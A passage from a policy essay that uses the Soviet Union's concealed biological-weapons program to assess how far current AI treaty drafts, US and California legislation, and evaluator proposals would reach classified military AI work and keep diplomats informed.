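Hoffman reports that Katayev and his colleague claimed Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. The rules would have made the clearest difference here, because a disclosure rule would have entitled Karpov's office to have the information and use it in a draft. Yazov could still have rejected the draft, but he would have had to argue about Sverdlovsk with someone who had been there.

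On January 11 Karpov would have had a choice between giving way and going to the international body as a protected official. It is hard to imagine him going to the body. Later that year he signed a reply that he knew was false, and he had more to lose than Pasechnik, who was already in Britain when he talked.

A treaty's technical staff should be able to start an inspection without waiting for one government to accuse another. If Britain had had a right of inspection, it could have requested an inspection after Pasechnik defected in late October 1989, before the Foreign Ministry wrote its draft. But the British and Americans didn't raise the matter even in private until May 1990, and the worries about Gorbachev that kept them quiet might well have kept them from using that right.

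So the Soviet Union would most likely still have denied the program in January 1990. But the Foreign Ministry would have known the denial was false, and the military would have had to prepare for inspectors who might arrive the next day.

### Would an informed official just lie better?

The obvious objection to telling diplomats more is that informed diplomats can still lie. Shevardnadze gave Baker a false answer even after receiving Zaikov's letter. An informed official may also lie more skillfully than an ignorant one, since he knows which statements to avoid. On this view, disclosure rules would lead honest diplomats to lie without getting rid of any weapons.

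Shevardnadze's case is a good argument against a rule that only informs officials. He learned part of the truth from a man who wanted to hide the rest, and nothing required him to act on it. What he knew still seems to have bothered him. If Alibek is right, he refused to sign one false reply, and he later hinted at his regret in his memoirs. A treaty could make such a refusal matter by requiring the foreign minister's personal signature every year and requiring that other members be told when it is missing.

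Each informed official is also one more person who might reveal the truth. Shevchenko, for example, defected and published the Defense Ministry's real reasons for opposing inspections. Even an honest diplomat couldn't have done that without knowing those reasons.

The other objection, which is largely right, is that a closed state will ignore its own access rules. A dictatorship can pass a disclosure law and then refuse to give anyone the clearance to use it. The domestic rules all depend on someone inside the state who can enforce them against the military, and in Moscow only the party leadership could have done that. A treaty with a closed state therefore has to rely more on foreign inspectors, interviews abroad and other governments' intelligence.

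The domestic rules are still useful there, mainly because leaders change. Yeltsin wanted to end the program in 1992 but had to depend on the generals who had run it. A treaty office with its own cleared staff and ten years of files could have told him where to look. Foreign inspectors could also ask to meet that staff and see a record of the sites they had visited. If the staff had never entered a military site, the inspectors would know not to put much trust in the country's assurances.

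### How far current AI proposals reach

Scher and colleagues' draft applies to military computers. It bans AI training above 10^24 operations and requires approval above 10^22. It would also move every large group of AI chips, including those owned by armies and intelligence agencies, to monitored sites. But it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and uses more automated monitoring instead. Though governments would probably insist on that, inspectors could then make the fewest visits to the sites where a state would be most likely to hide a violation.

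The draft does less to inform a country's own treaty officials. Each member must set up a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish illegal research, but the article requiring this agency doesn't give it a right to enter military sites. The United States and China could place auditors in high-risk organizations. Everything the treaty's technical body learned would go to both countries' verification efforts, which would build on their intelligence services. American diplomats might still be among the last to learn of a violation by their own country.

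In the United States, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even within the company. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the government could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep people in charge of AI research. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months.

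The sponsors describe the bill as a set of rules for companies. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, doesn't mention classified projects or models that a government agency trains itself. If a company trained a model under a secret defense contract, the evaluators might be in the same building but lack the clearance to see it. The evaluators would also work for the government, so if government leaders had approved the violation, they could order the evaluators not to tell the diplomats.

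Independent evaluators would be harder to silence. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking AI companies to let in several outside organizations, give them full control over what they write, and let them report disagreements with one another or with company staff. The Soviet Foreign Ministry's replies to the Americans left out this kind of disagreement. The letter includes no requests to defense ministries, though.

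California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects AI company employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't cover most classified work. An engineer who gave classified details to a state official could also face federal prosecution. A diplomat in Karpov's position would get no protection, because he doesn't work for an AI company. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out the law to influence AI rules elsewhere, which could spread these gaps along with the protections.

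Patell and Guest deal with classified government work most directly. They suggest that the Defense Department stop using waivers for special access programs based on AI, so that more members of Congress would learn about them. They would also have the under secretary of defense for policy, who helps oversee these programs, take part in diplomacy. They want to reassure other countries that the United States won't use powerful AI to destroy them, but they admit that announcing such rules could suggest that new AI weapons are on the way. Under their plan, at least one person who knows about the programs would talk with foreign diplomats. But the under secretary works for the defense secretary, so the State Department would still depend on the Defense Department for the truth.
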